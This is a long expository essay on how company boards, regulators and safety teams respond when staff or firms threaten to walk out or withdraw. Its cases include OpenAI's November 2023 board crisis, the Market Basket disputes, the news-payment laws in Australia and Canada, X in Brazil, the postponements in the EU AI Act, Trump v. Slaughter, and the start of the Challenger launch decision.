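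People also differ in how many others they need to see leave first. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how much can depend on one person. If one engineer would leave regardless, a second would leave once one person had gone, a third once two had, and so on up to the hundredth, all 100 would leave. But if the second engineer waited for two departures, only the first would leave. These two workforces would look almost the same in a survey of the engineers' opinions, so a board can be badly wrong about how its staff will react even if it knows roughly what they think.

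A public letter lets people coordinate before anyone resigns. The first few signatories take a risk, but signing carries little risk once hundreds of names are on the page, and nobody has to leave if the board gives in. Some people will sign because they expect the threat to work, so not everyone who signs would actually resign.

A board could try to make staying as safe as leaving. Larkfield's directors might deposit money with an outside bank to guarantee that every engineer who stayed would end up with at least 95, even if the company collapsed. The rival's offer of 90 would then attract nobody. If the engineers trusted the guarantee, the board might never have to pay it, but it would need to have the money.

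### The director whose vote decides

Some directors may also give in before others. Suppose Larkfield's five directors would hold out for 3, 8, 12, 30 and 60 days. If they decide by majority, the board concedes on day 12, when the third director gives up, so the investors can ignore the two most stubborn directors. If an early release needed four votes, the board would last 30 days, and if it needed all five, the board would last 60 days.

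The limits also affect one another. A director who would have held out for 12 days may give in sooner after two colleagues publicly change their minds, because the board is then less likely to win.

OpenAI's board had six members when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, were two of the six, and the other four voted for the dismissal, which was the smallest possible majority. With Altman and Brockman off the board, one of the four could change sides and still be outvoted, but a second change would have produced a tie.

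### OpenAI from 16 to 22 November 2023

Much of the evidence about that week comes from the 2026 trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and accused its leaders of betraying its purpose. GeekWire noted that Musk's side selected many of the exhibits to support its claims. The witnesses had also had years to reconsider their actions, so messages from the time are a better guide than their testimony to what people were thinking.

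Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of its directors, had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

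On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They told Murati that night. Field and Lopatto's trial coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, reports that they had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side or consulted Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion. Sutskever wanted secrecy because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, but it also meant that nobody outside the board was ready to defend the decision. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

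The board announced at noon on Friday that it had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had warned Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, only 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, had resigned by that night. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been an "evil coup". Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way.

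By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers to create a subsidiary for Altman's team and were ready to file them on Monday morning. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion.

The directors also looked for help over the weekend, discussing a merger with Anthropic and whether Dario Amodei might run OpenAI. Toner called this "an option worth considering" among difficult ones. Sutskever opposed a merger and recalled that the other directors were much more supportive. By his account, the two sides spoke very briefly, and the idea went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

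On Sunday the board declared that it "firmly stands by its decision". But Altman privately told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to agree on a new board, and that he and Nadella had rejected the proposal. Murati, who by then wanted Altman back, told him that a letter from the staff "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The board replaced her that night with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

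On Monday, employees threatened in a letter to resign and join Altman at Microsoft unless the directors stepped down and reinstated him. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed. Within days, more than 750 of the roughly 770 employees had signed.

By Tuesday the main question was who would sit on the new board. Altman texted Microsoft's executives about candidates, and they turned some down. Nadella later acknowledged objecting to two people because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire, but testified that the board could have ignored him. Altman settled for a board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with Taylor handling an investigation into the dismissal. OpenAI announced Altman's return late that night, already Wednesday 22 November in New York.

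The old directors had conceded the main point, but not everything. D'Angelo kept a seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until 2024. Altman had also agreed to an investigation by people he hadn't wholly chosen. He told Microsoft that this arrangement was "bullshit" but that he would accept it to save the company.

### Why the directors gave way

After Sutskever changed sides, the other three directors could still outvote him, and they held out for another day. His switch probably hurt their case more than their voting position, since he had written the memo against Altman and was now asking for Altman's return. D'Angelo, who was already negotiating, may have been the director who mattered most, but the messages don't show who gave in first.

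McCauley testified that she had thought of OpenAI as "structured to resist pressure from investors". The structure kept Microsoft from voting the directors out, but not from offering to hire the staff. Toner testified that this offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Without it, people who resigned would have lost valuable unvested shares and had to find new jobs one by one. The dismissal also coincided with an offer to buy employees' shares, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, so many of them had money at stake that month.

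The directors also had good reason to believe Microsoft. Nadella said hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if they left for a competitor. Microsoft's announcement was therefore close to a forecast of what it would do anyway if the board refused.

Microsoft's offer also changed what a collapse would mean. At a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. That view is defensible given the mission, because closing could be better than building something dangerous. For a director who thinks collapse is no worse than conceding, the critical risk is 1, and no threat of collapse should work.

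But Toner's argument is much stronger if the work stops when the company does. If nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, the same people would have carried on with much the same work, and no nonprofit board could have overruled their employer. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission. The offer made a collapse both more likely and more harmful. An equally generous offer from an employer the directors considered more careful would also have made a mass exit more likely, but they would have had less reason to fear it. This may be one reason they were interested in Anthropic.

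Some people who signed the letter may have been worried about safety themselves. Sutskever is the clearest example. In his memo, he had accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra. He testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would fit its mission, but he did not think November 2023 was such a case.

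Sutskever also owned about $4 billion of vested OpenAI shares at the time, according to Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. He testified that he was not worried about losing them. Outsiders can't check whether this is true, and they know even less about the other signatories' motives.

A person who signs in order to keep a company together might well stay if the threat fails. If the directors had refused, they would probably have lost fewer people than had signed. But losing even half the staff could have been too much, and the directors could find out how many would leave only by taking the risk.

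### Whether the dispute was about safety

The stated reason for the dismissal was candour, and people who were there still disagree about how much safety had to do with it. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley confirmed six incidents that had contributed. In three of them, by her account, Altman misreported or bypassed the safety review of a product:

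- He told the board that the company's safety board had approved three enhancements to the GPT-4 model.
- He did not disclose that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a joint safety review.
- He claimed that the legal department had said a later version, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a review.

The other three were his slowness to add an AI safety expert to the board, his failure to tell the directors before releasing ChatGPT, and a false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave.

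Murati testified that her own complaints were "completely management related". Nadella said he didn't think safety was the problem, and Altman told the court he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. Some of the evidence against Altman was second-hand. Sutskever admitted that he had taken Murati's word about GPT-4 Turbo without asking the lawyer involved, and that he didn't know whether the model had gone through review.

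Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a safety dispute. Directors who can't inspect the technology themselves depend on the chief executive to tell them which reviews have taken place. If they stop believing those reports, they can't oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless. But OpenAI's board was not refusing a particular release, as Larkfield's is, and nobody was threatening it to force a release.

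The staff and the public heard almost none of this at the time. Nadella testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors and suspected "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. An employee who might have sided with the board had one vague sentence to go on. A list of the disputed safety reviews could have given employees who doubted Altman a reason to speak up, and the others might then have been less sure that everybody was leaving. Some employees would still have wanted Altman back whatever he had done.

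Murati was in the best position to change those expectations. According to Toner, Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" its decision before she would continue as interim chief executive, and she did not tell her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and didn't realise that "she was the wind". The directors could have asked for her public support before they voted, but they gave her less than a day's notice.

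### Market Basket in 2014

Market Basket's directors faced the same kind of threat, although the company's disputes had nothing to do with safety. *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas* (Laster, 2026), a ruling by Delaware's Court of Chancery, describes both disputes. The chain belongs to the Demoulas family, whose two branches had been suing each other since 1990. Arthur T. Demoulas, who became chief executive in 2008, ran the stores very well and thought the company should have "only one boss".

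In June 2014 a relative who had usually supported Arthur switched sides, giving the other branch of the family a majority of the shares. That branch replaced two directors, and the new board majority fired Arthur for failing to give the board information or meet its members when asked. Employees walked out, customers boycotted the stores, and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and came close to bankruptcy. One director testified that all the stores eventually closed.

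In July Arthur proposed that he and his three sisters buy out the other branch of the family. They agreed with that branch on $1.6 billion in August, borrowed the money, and Arthur returned as chief executive. The sale let the two sides negotiate a price instead of fighting over who would run the company, which one side had to lose. OpenAI's nonprofit directors could not settle their dispute this way because they had no controlling stake to sell.

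Laster mentions no rival that offered these workers jobs, so staff can evidently walk out together without such an offer. The chain shared its profits with its employees, and they were fiercely loyal to it. Their managers could also coordinate them. Arthur had asked his top lieutenant more than once whether they could get store managers to lock the doors if the other branch fired him. If the manager has already locked the store, cashiers don't have to guess what their colleagues will do. Arthur denied any part in the walkout. Laster thought he was responsible without having given a direct order, as Henry II was for the murder of Thomas Becket.

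Laster adds that the boycott ended up helping the company by making customers more loyal to the brand. It also left Arthur with a reputation as someone who could shut the business down.

### Market Basket in 2025

After the buyout, Arthur owned about 28 per cent of the company, his sisters together owned about 61 per cent, and a trust for their children held the rest. The sisters soon felt that Arthur was excluding them, and from 2019 to 2023 they put three independent directors on the five-member board, one at a time. Arthur opposed the first two and refused to meet them before they joined.

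In August 2024 the three directors gave Arthur a list of issues. They wanted budgets, a say over investments above $10 million, presentations from other senior managers, a successor from outside his immediate family, and no celebration of the 2014 walkout. A large publicity campaign for the walkout's tenth anniversary began five days later, and Arthur did nothing to stop it. Jay Hachigian, one of the three, thought it "dangerous to be reminding the public of a boycott". In terms of the reputation models, the campaign reminded people that Arthur's supporters had carried out their threat before.

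The directors had already considered the alternatives. In 2024 Hachigian had listed four options: doing nothing, selling the company, selling one family's stake, or replacing Arthur. He thought replacing Arthur might disrupt the stores, but less than replacing him later would. In January 2025 Arthur asked each director whether they would dismiss him despite the company's strong results, and two said they would in some circumstances. Hachigian then approached a possible interim chief executive. He and another director also asked a retired company executive whether the staff would walk out, and the executive doubted they would.

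That spring the directors heard rumours that Arthur's main lieutenants were preparing another walkout and boycott. They formed a committee that excluded Arthur's remaining ally on the board, and they suspended Arthur and key members of his team while a law firm investigated. The suspensions took away the authority of the managers best placed to close the stores. But suspending popular managers could also have started the walkout the directors feared.

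Arthur's side responded with a campaign on social media and in the press. A website published the directors' and sisters' contact details, which led to death threats. The campaign promoted a *Boston Globe* opinion piece that called for a boycott, and lieutenants who had been suspended trespassed on company property to rally support. The stores do not seem to have shut again, though some customers may have stayed away. Laster's summary of the campaign describes no walkout or closures, and in April 2026 he wrote that the business had ninety stores and almost $8 billion in annual revenue.

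The investigation did not clear Arthur. The directors tried mediation, and when it failed they dismissed him and asked the Delaware court to confirm that they had acted properly. By the time of the trial, nobody disputed their legal power to dismiss him. Arthur argued that the directors had acted in bad faith to benefit his sisters, and on 20 April 2026 Laster ruled that he had not proved it.

Laster accepted that Arthur was good at running the business. One director, Steve Collins, had privately given him an A for management and a D for his stewardship of the family. The board had raised Arthur's pay in April 2024, which Arthur took as proof that his job was safe. But Laster held that directors may consider more than performance, and that Arthur's resistance to oversight gave them a rational basis for concluding that he threatened the company. Under this lenient test, a court asks whether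 directors acted honestly and rationally, so the ruling doesn't establish that a walkout was coming or that the suspensions prevented one.

### What differed between the disputes

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Market Basket, 2014 | Market Basket, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Nonprofit board in control; largest investor wanted Altman back | New majority that depended on one relative | Sisters with about 61 per cent supported the change |
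| Preparation | Interim chief executive had less than a day's notice | Dismissal soon after the majority changed | Years of board changes, months of planning |
| Timing | Altman dismissed first, allies still in their posts | Arthur dismissed before the walkout | Arthur and his lieutenants suspended before any walkout |
| Explanation | One sentence about candour | Failure to inform and meet the board | List of issues, investigation and mediation before dismissal |
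| Jobs elsewhere | Microsoft offered to hire the staff | No known offer | No known offer |
| Result | Board reinstated Altman and mostly resigned | Majority owners sold for $1.6 billion | Dismissal stood in court |

The support of majority owners was not enough, because Market Basket's board had it in 2014 and still lost. A walkout did not require a rival job offer, though the offer at OpenAI clearly strengthened the one there. The 2025 board differed from the other two in its preparation, its timing and the process it followed before the dismissal. Because these differences occurred together, nobody can tell which of them mattered, or whether Market Basket's employees had just become less willing to fight for Arthur after eleven years.

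These three cases are also not independent tests. Arthur's sisters had been on his side in 2014, and their directors planned the 2025 suspension with that walkout in mind. As with strikes, threats that worked quietly leave no record, and few outsiders hear of a dismissal that the staff accept.

In all three disputes the staff wanted a particular person back. But Larkfield's board is withholding a product, and its engineers are working on the repair. They might resent the delay's effect on their shares, but they have seen the fault and are less likely than the investors to dismiss it. The directors could show the engineers the full test results before announcing the decision, and ask the most respected ones to explain it to the others. If those engineers refused, the directors would at least know before the vote.

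## Regulators facing companies that threaten to leave

Most of the pressure on a regulator comes from the companies it regulates, which can threaten to leave the country or withdraw a product there unless the rules change. A regulator has no investors, and its staff rarely threaten to resign because it refused a licence.

### What leaving costs the company

Suppose Larkfield has repaired its product and now sells it in several countries, one of which requires an independent inspection of every new version. Larkfield earns $30 million a year there, and the inspections would cost it $8 million, so it would gain $22 million by staying if no other country were affected. But other governments may copy the rule. If ten similar countries, each with the same inspection costs, are 20 percentage points more likely to adopt it when Larkfield complies than when it leaves, complying costs another $16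 million on average. Larkfield would still gain $6 million by staying. At 30 points, the precedent would cost $24 million and staying would lose Larkfield $2 million, so it would have a financial reason to carry out its threat to leave.

The precedent matters only if leaving would discourage other governments from copying the rule. If they will copy it anyway, Larkfield gains nothing by giving up a profitable market. A regulator can estimate a company's local sales, but it has to guess what the company believes other governments will do.

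A threat to withdraw part of a service is easier to believe than a threat to leave, because it costs the company less to carry out. Larkfield would remove a feature that earned it $2 million a year if that let it avoid the inspections, even if no other country was watching.

### Why a patient regulator may still give way

The officials who enforce a rule lose very little when a company leaves, so they could hold out almost indefinitely in a war of attrition. But users lose a service and local businesses lose customers, and both complain to politicians, who can change the law or cut the regulator's budget. The company therefore only has to outlast the politicians. Audience costs, the political penalty for backing down publicly, may not keep politicians firm, since voters who want the service back may welcome a retreat.

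A regulator can also give way simply because it wants the best for the public. Suppose Larkfield's product is worth $90 million a year to the public with inspections, but only $50 million without them because injuries would cost $40 million. If Larkfield left, the public would get nothing. With the precedent at $16 million, Larkfield would rather pay for inspections than leave, so the regulator should announce that it will never grant an exemption. But once Larkfield seems about to leave, granting one would let the public keep $50 million a year in value. If Larkfield expects the regulator to grant an exemption then, it has a reason to threaten to leave even though it would have complied.

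The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A policy is time-inconsistent if it is best when a government announces it but no longer best once people have acted. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want houses on a flood plain. If people believed it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, protecting them makes sense, so people who foresee this build houses there anyway.

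Lenders have a similar difficulty, which the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modelled it in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995). Suppose a bank lends $10 million to a project that turns out to need $10 million more and will then return $15 million. The bank would not have lent $20 million to get back $15 million. But the first loan is already spent, so the bank gains $5 million by making the second. Borrowers who expect this will start bad projects. A company that builds its business around a design that breaks the rules, and then asks for more time, relies on the same reasoning.

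In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, spreading credit among many small lenders prevents rescues, because the first lender can't afford the second loan and bringing in a new lender makes the rescue less profitable. A government could similarly require a second body to approve any exemption. The drawback is that slow but worthwhile projects also lose their funding in the model, and a company with a good case for an exemption might not get one.

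### Australia and Canada: paying for news

In February 2021 the Australian government was about to pass a code to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers. The code would let the treasurer designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with publishers. If the two sides couldn't agree, an arbitrator would choose one side's final offer. On 18 February Facebook blocked news on its Australian service without warning. Five days later it agreed to restore the news.

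The government made concessions too, but it kept the arbitration. According to the Australian Treasury's *Additional amendments to News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2021), the treasurer would give a platform a month's notice before designating it and take account of the deals the platform had already made. The government also confirmed that the code covered only platforms that carried news. In the Australian Treasury's *Doorstop interview, Parliament House, Canberra* (2021), the treasurer, Josh Frydenberg, called Australia "a proxy battle for the world" and said Facebook and Google knew other countries were watching.

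Google and Meta later signed more than 30 deals with publishers, 13 of them Meta's. According to the Australian Treasury's *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025), a 2022 review found that the companies would have been very unlikely to do so without the code. Meta's deals were reportedly worth about A$70 million a year. But in 2024 Meta said it would not renew them, and a platform could avoid the code by no longer carrying news.

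Australia's parliament closed this gap in August 2026. Large search and social media companies must now pay a levy of 2.5 per cent of their local advertising revenue, whether or not they carry news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*). They can avoid it by making deals with at least eight news businesses. Each dollar paid to a large publisher takes $1.50 off the bill, and each dollar paid to a smaller one takes off $2. A company that owed A$100 million could clear its bill by paying large publishers about A$67 million. Blocking news would not reduce what it owes. It could still threaten to leave Australia, but leaving would mean giving up all its advertising revenue there.

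Canada passed a law similar to the Australian code in 2023, and Meta began blocking news there that August. Meta had said news made up less than 3 per cent of what people saw in their Facebook feeds, and early outside estimates showed no clear fall in Canadian use. The government had estimated the law would cost Meta C$62 million a year. Blocking news was probably cheaper for Meta than complying, and by doing so it also warned other countries against passing similar laws.

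Google threatened to remove news as well, but a search engine has more to lose by doing so. In November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year in return for an exemption. The government also compromised, accepting less than the roughly C$172 million it had expected and giving Google a fixed bill instead of an open-ended one.

Meta's news block was still in force in November 2026, according to *Canada and Meta are talking again, but Facebook's news blackout remains* (Murray, 2026). *Ottawa won't change Online News Act, despite U.S. objections* (Osman and Patriquin, 2026) reported that the government said in January it had "no intention" of changing the law. But Politico later reported that Canada had been close to exempting Meta as part of trade talks with the United States, which collapsed in August. Under the proposal, described in *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential'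 following reports of possible deal* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), Meta would restore news, seek commercial deals with publishers and pay for two jobs at the body that distributes Google's money. Politico's report relies on one unnamed official, and the minister responsible has refused to discuss the talks.

If Canada accepted such terms, Meta would have done much better by blocking news for three years than Google did by settling. Google's agreement expires in 2029 (howardalaw, 2026, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*), and Google would then have good reason to ask for the same treatment. The government also has to consider how the block affects users. An article in Policy Options (2026) argued for repealing the law because influencers' commentary and short videos had largely replaced reported news on Meta's platforms.

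### Brazil and the European Union

In Brazil, Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered the social network X to block accounts accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democratic institutions. X refused, and in August 2024 it closed its Brazilian office but kept its service running. This would have let it keep its roughly 20 million Brazilian users while leaving the court nobody in the country to hold responsible. Moraes suspended the service on 30 August. X then blocked the accounts, named a legal representative and paid about $5 million in fines, and the service returned on 8 October.

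Moraes won because X could no longer keep operating in Brazil while ignoring the orders. The court also took money from the accounts of Starlink, a separate company linked to X's owner, Elon Musk. Critics called the orders censorship and objected to one judge having so much power. The court made X comply, but that doesn't settle whether the orders were right.

OpenAI's threat to the European Union was much weaker. In May 2023 Altman told reporters that OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act, but "if we can't comply we will cease operating". Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI was concerned that the law might treat its general-purpose models as high-risk. The final Act put such models in a separate category with different duties. TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied on this point in 2022, so the change may have had nothing to do with Altman's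 remark. OpenAI had also just shown that it would adapt to keep a market. After Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, the company withdrew it from Italy, but restored it within a month with new privacy information and age checks.

| Dispute | Company's threat | What happened | Who moved | Was it about safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Australia, 2021 | Block news | Meta blocked it for about a week | Both | No, payment |
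| Meta, Canada, from 2023 | Block news | Block still in force in late 2026 | Neither so far | No, payment |
| Google, Canada, 2023 | Block news | Google kept news | Both | No, payment |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Closed its office but kept its service | Court suspended the service | X | Partly, but mainly speech and the court's authority |
| OpenAI, EU, 2023 | Stop operating if it couldn't comply | OpenAI stayed | OpenAI withdrew the remark | Yes |

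The companies held out longest when they could give up a small part of their business and keep the rest. A safety regulator should therefore check whether a company could avoid a rule by withdrawing one feature. Withdrawing it may be a good result if the feature is the dangerous part, but it is a bad one if the company keeps the dangerous part and removes something people need.

The news disputes were about money, which the two sides could divide, as Google and Canada did. Safety rules are often harder to divide, but a government can usually postpone them.

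### Postponement as a concession

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants and assessing people for loans. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package took effect six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also postponed duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

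Postponing a rule is a bigger concession than it looks, because companies save the cost of complying for the whole delay. The Act also mostly exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin, unless their makers later change them significantly, so a later start exempts more systems for good. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 spent money that their slower rivals saved, so they may wait next time too.

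The European Commission gave practical reasons when it proposed the delay in November 2025. Europe's standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline and still had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. Many member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission proposed starting the duties once the standards and other guidance were ready, with the later dates as a limit. The final law instead starts the duties on those later dates.

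Critics thought the Commission was giving in to industry. European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, called the wider package a major rollback of protections. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had asked for a two-year pause, and the US government was attacking the EU's digital rules. That month a Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one.

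The timing fits both explanations, because the standards were falling behind during the same months. Duties that didn't depend on the missing standards are more informative. Those for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, began in August 2025 as planned, although industry had asked for a delay there too. A voluntary code explaining how to comply had appeared three weeks earlier. This suggests that the lack of standards mattered. But the Commission also proposed dropping a requirement to register certain systems that their makers had judged not to be high-risk, which late standards can't explain.

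The late standards and the industry pressure were also partly connected. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half the members of the committee writing the standards came from companies or consultancies. Industry could benefit from the slow work even if these members didn't delay it deliberately. The Act also lets the Commission write its own specifications when standards are missing. The late standards probably justified some delay, and the pressure probably made the Commission less willing to look for another way to keep the date.

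### Officials whom politicians can't dismiss

If a government knows it will be tempted to give way, it can hand the decision to someone who won't. Kenneth Rogoff made this argument about central banks in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985). A government may be tempted to raise employment by allowing surprise inflation. People expect this and raise wages and prices in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. Rogoff proposed appointing a "conservative" central banker, who cares more about inflation than the public does.

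In the Larkfield example, suppose the government appoints a regulator who gives injuries two and a half times the weight the public does. This regulator values the uninspected product at −$10 million (90 − 100), so would rather let Larkfield leave than exempt it. If Larkfield expects this, it pays for the inspections, and the public gets $90 million instead of $50 million.

Rogoff also found that the banker should not be too conservative, because one who is would do too little for employment after an unexpected shock. A strict regulator has the same drawback. If Larkfield really can't afford the inspections, it will leave, and the public will lose the $50 million that an exemption would have saved. On these figures, the strict regulator is better only if Larkfield is more than 56 per cent likely to comply (50 ÷ 90).

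Appointing a strict regulator achieves little if ministers can dismiss them as soon as Larkfield threatens to leave. Protection from dismissal therefore matters as much as the choice of regulator. Moraes was well protected, because Brazilian Supreme Court judges can serve until they are 75 and only the Senate can remove them.

Most of the evidence on independence comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared rich countries and found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, with no clear loss of growth. But voters' dislike of inflation may explain both the independence and the lower inflation. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) found that in developing countries the legal rules predicted inflation poorly, while inflation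 was higher where governors changed more often. High inflation may itself lead to governors being replaced, but the result is still a reason not to rely on legal guarantees.

There is less evidence for other regulators. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003) that electricity prices were lower in American states that elected their utility regulators. How regulators are chosen therefore seems to affect whom they favour, but this doesn't show that a protected safety regulator would stand up to a company threatening to leave.

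### Trump v. Slaughter

For 90 years, Congress could protect the members of many federal commissions from dismissal without cause. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025, and she sued. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the protection was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*, 2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, and that the president must be able to remove anyone who uses that power.

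The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. One affected agency protects people from unsafe products such as toys, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The ruling changes much less for agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration, whose single head the president could already dismiss.

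In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. Either way, Rogoff's argument still has legal support in the United States for interest rates but probably not for product safety.

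A company that wants an American commission to back down can now take its threat to the president, who can dismiss commissioners who refuse. The president could also dismiss commissioners for being too lenient, so the ruling makes commissions more dependent on the president but not always weaker. The Court did not decide whether the president can also directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by agency heads. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad".

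Congress can still slow a president down. The Congressional Research Service mentions requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a bare majority, before a commission can act. The effect on safety would depend on whether a product needs approval before it goes on sale. If it does, these rules make a refusal harder to reverse, and a president who fired too many commissioners would leave the company waiting. If the commission instead has to vote to take a dangerous product off the market, the company can keep selling it until enough members agree.

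## Safety teams without a veto

A commission can at least vote no, but if managers reject a safety team's advice, the release goes ahead. The team then has to make somebody else change course, which Schelling thought was harder than holding a position. Its members can take the matter to more senior people, tell outsiders, or resign.

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic study of this choice. Exit means leaving an organisation, and voice means trying to change it by complaining. Hirschman began with Nigeria's railway, which stayed bad even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, switched to lorries. A safety team can decline in the same way, because each resignation in protest removes someone who was willing to object.

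Managers listen harder to people who might leave, so the possibility of exit strengthens voice. Loyalty also helps by keeping people in place long enough to argue. But Hirschman saw that loyalty could also make dissenters harmless. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration to argue against it. Johnson greeted one as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Their colleagues could predict their objections and, after hearing them, feel that they had considered the other side.

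### Staying or leaving

In a hypothetical case, Larkfield's managers have overruled a safety engineer about one release, and ten similar decisions lie ahead. Each dangerous release prevented counts as 100. An engineer who stays and changes one decision in ten prevents one release on average, worth 100. An engineer who resigns publicly might have a 30 per cent chance of stopping the present release, worth 30. If a more compliant replacement changes only 3 per cent of the later decisions, that adds another 30, for a total of 60.

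| Engineer's situation | Stay | Resign publicly |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 100 | 60 |
| Staying changes only 5 per cent of decisions | 50 | 60 |
| Replacement is just as persuasive | 100 | 130 |
| Safety work elsewhere is worth another 50 | 100 | 110 |

The comparison leaves out salary, shares and conscience, and nobody knows the real percentages. People who want to keep a good job can easily overestimate their influence.

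In the first row, the engineer would stay even after being overruled. The managers can work this out, so they can dismiss a threat to resign. The engineer stays because they believe a worse person would take over, and this belief weakens the threat, much as fear of a careless rival weakens a board. The threat becomes believable again if the engineer has a good job available elsewhere.

Each engineer can carry out a threat to resign only once. A public resignation may bring a week of attention, but the engineer then no longer sees the test results or attends the meetings. An engineer who threatens to resign and then stays will find the next threat harder to make.

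### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the night before Challenger's launch would be unusually cold. They feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints would respond too slowly in the cold to hold back the burning gas. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed that evening's events in its report later that year.

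Thiokol's engineers and managers spoke to NASA by telephone from 8:45 p.m. The company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. That was their temperature on the coldest launch so far, when gas had leaked badly past a seal. The forecast put the O-rings below 30°F.

NASA's George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He also objected that the evidence about cold looked inconclusive, because gas had leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F too.

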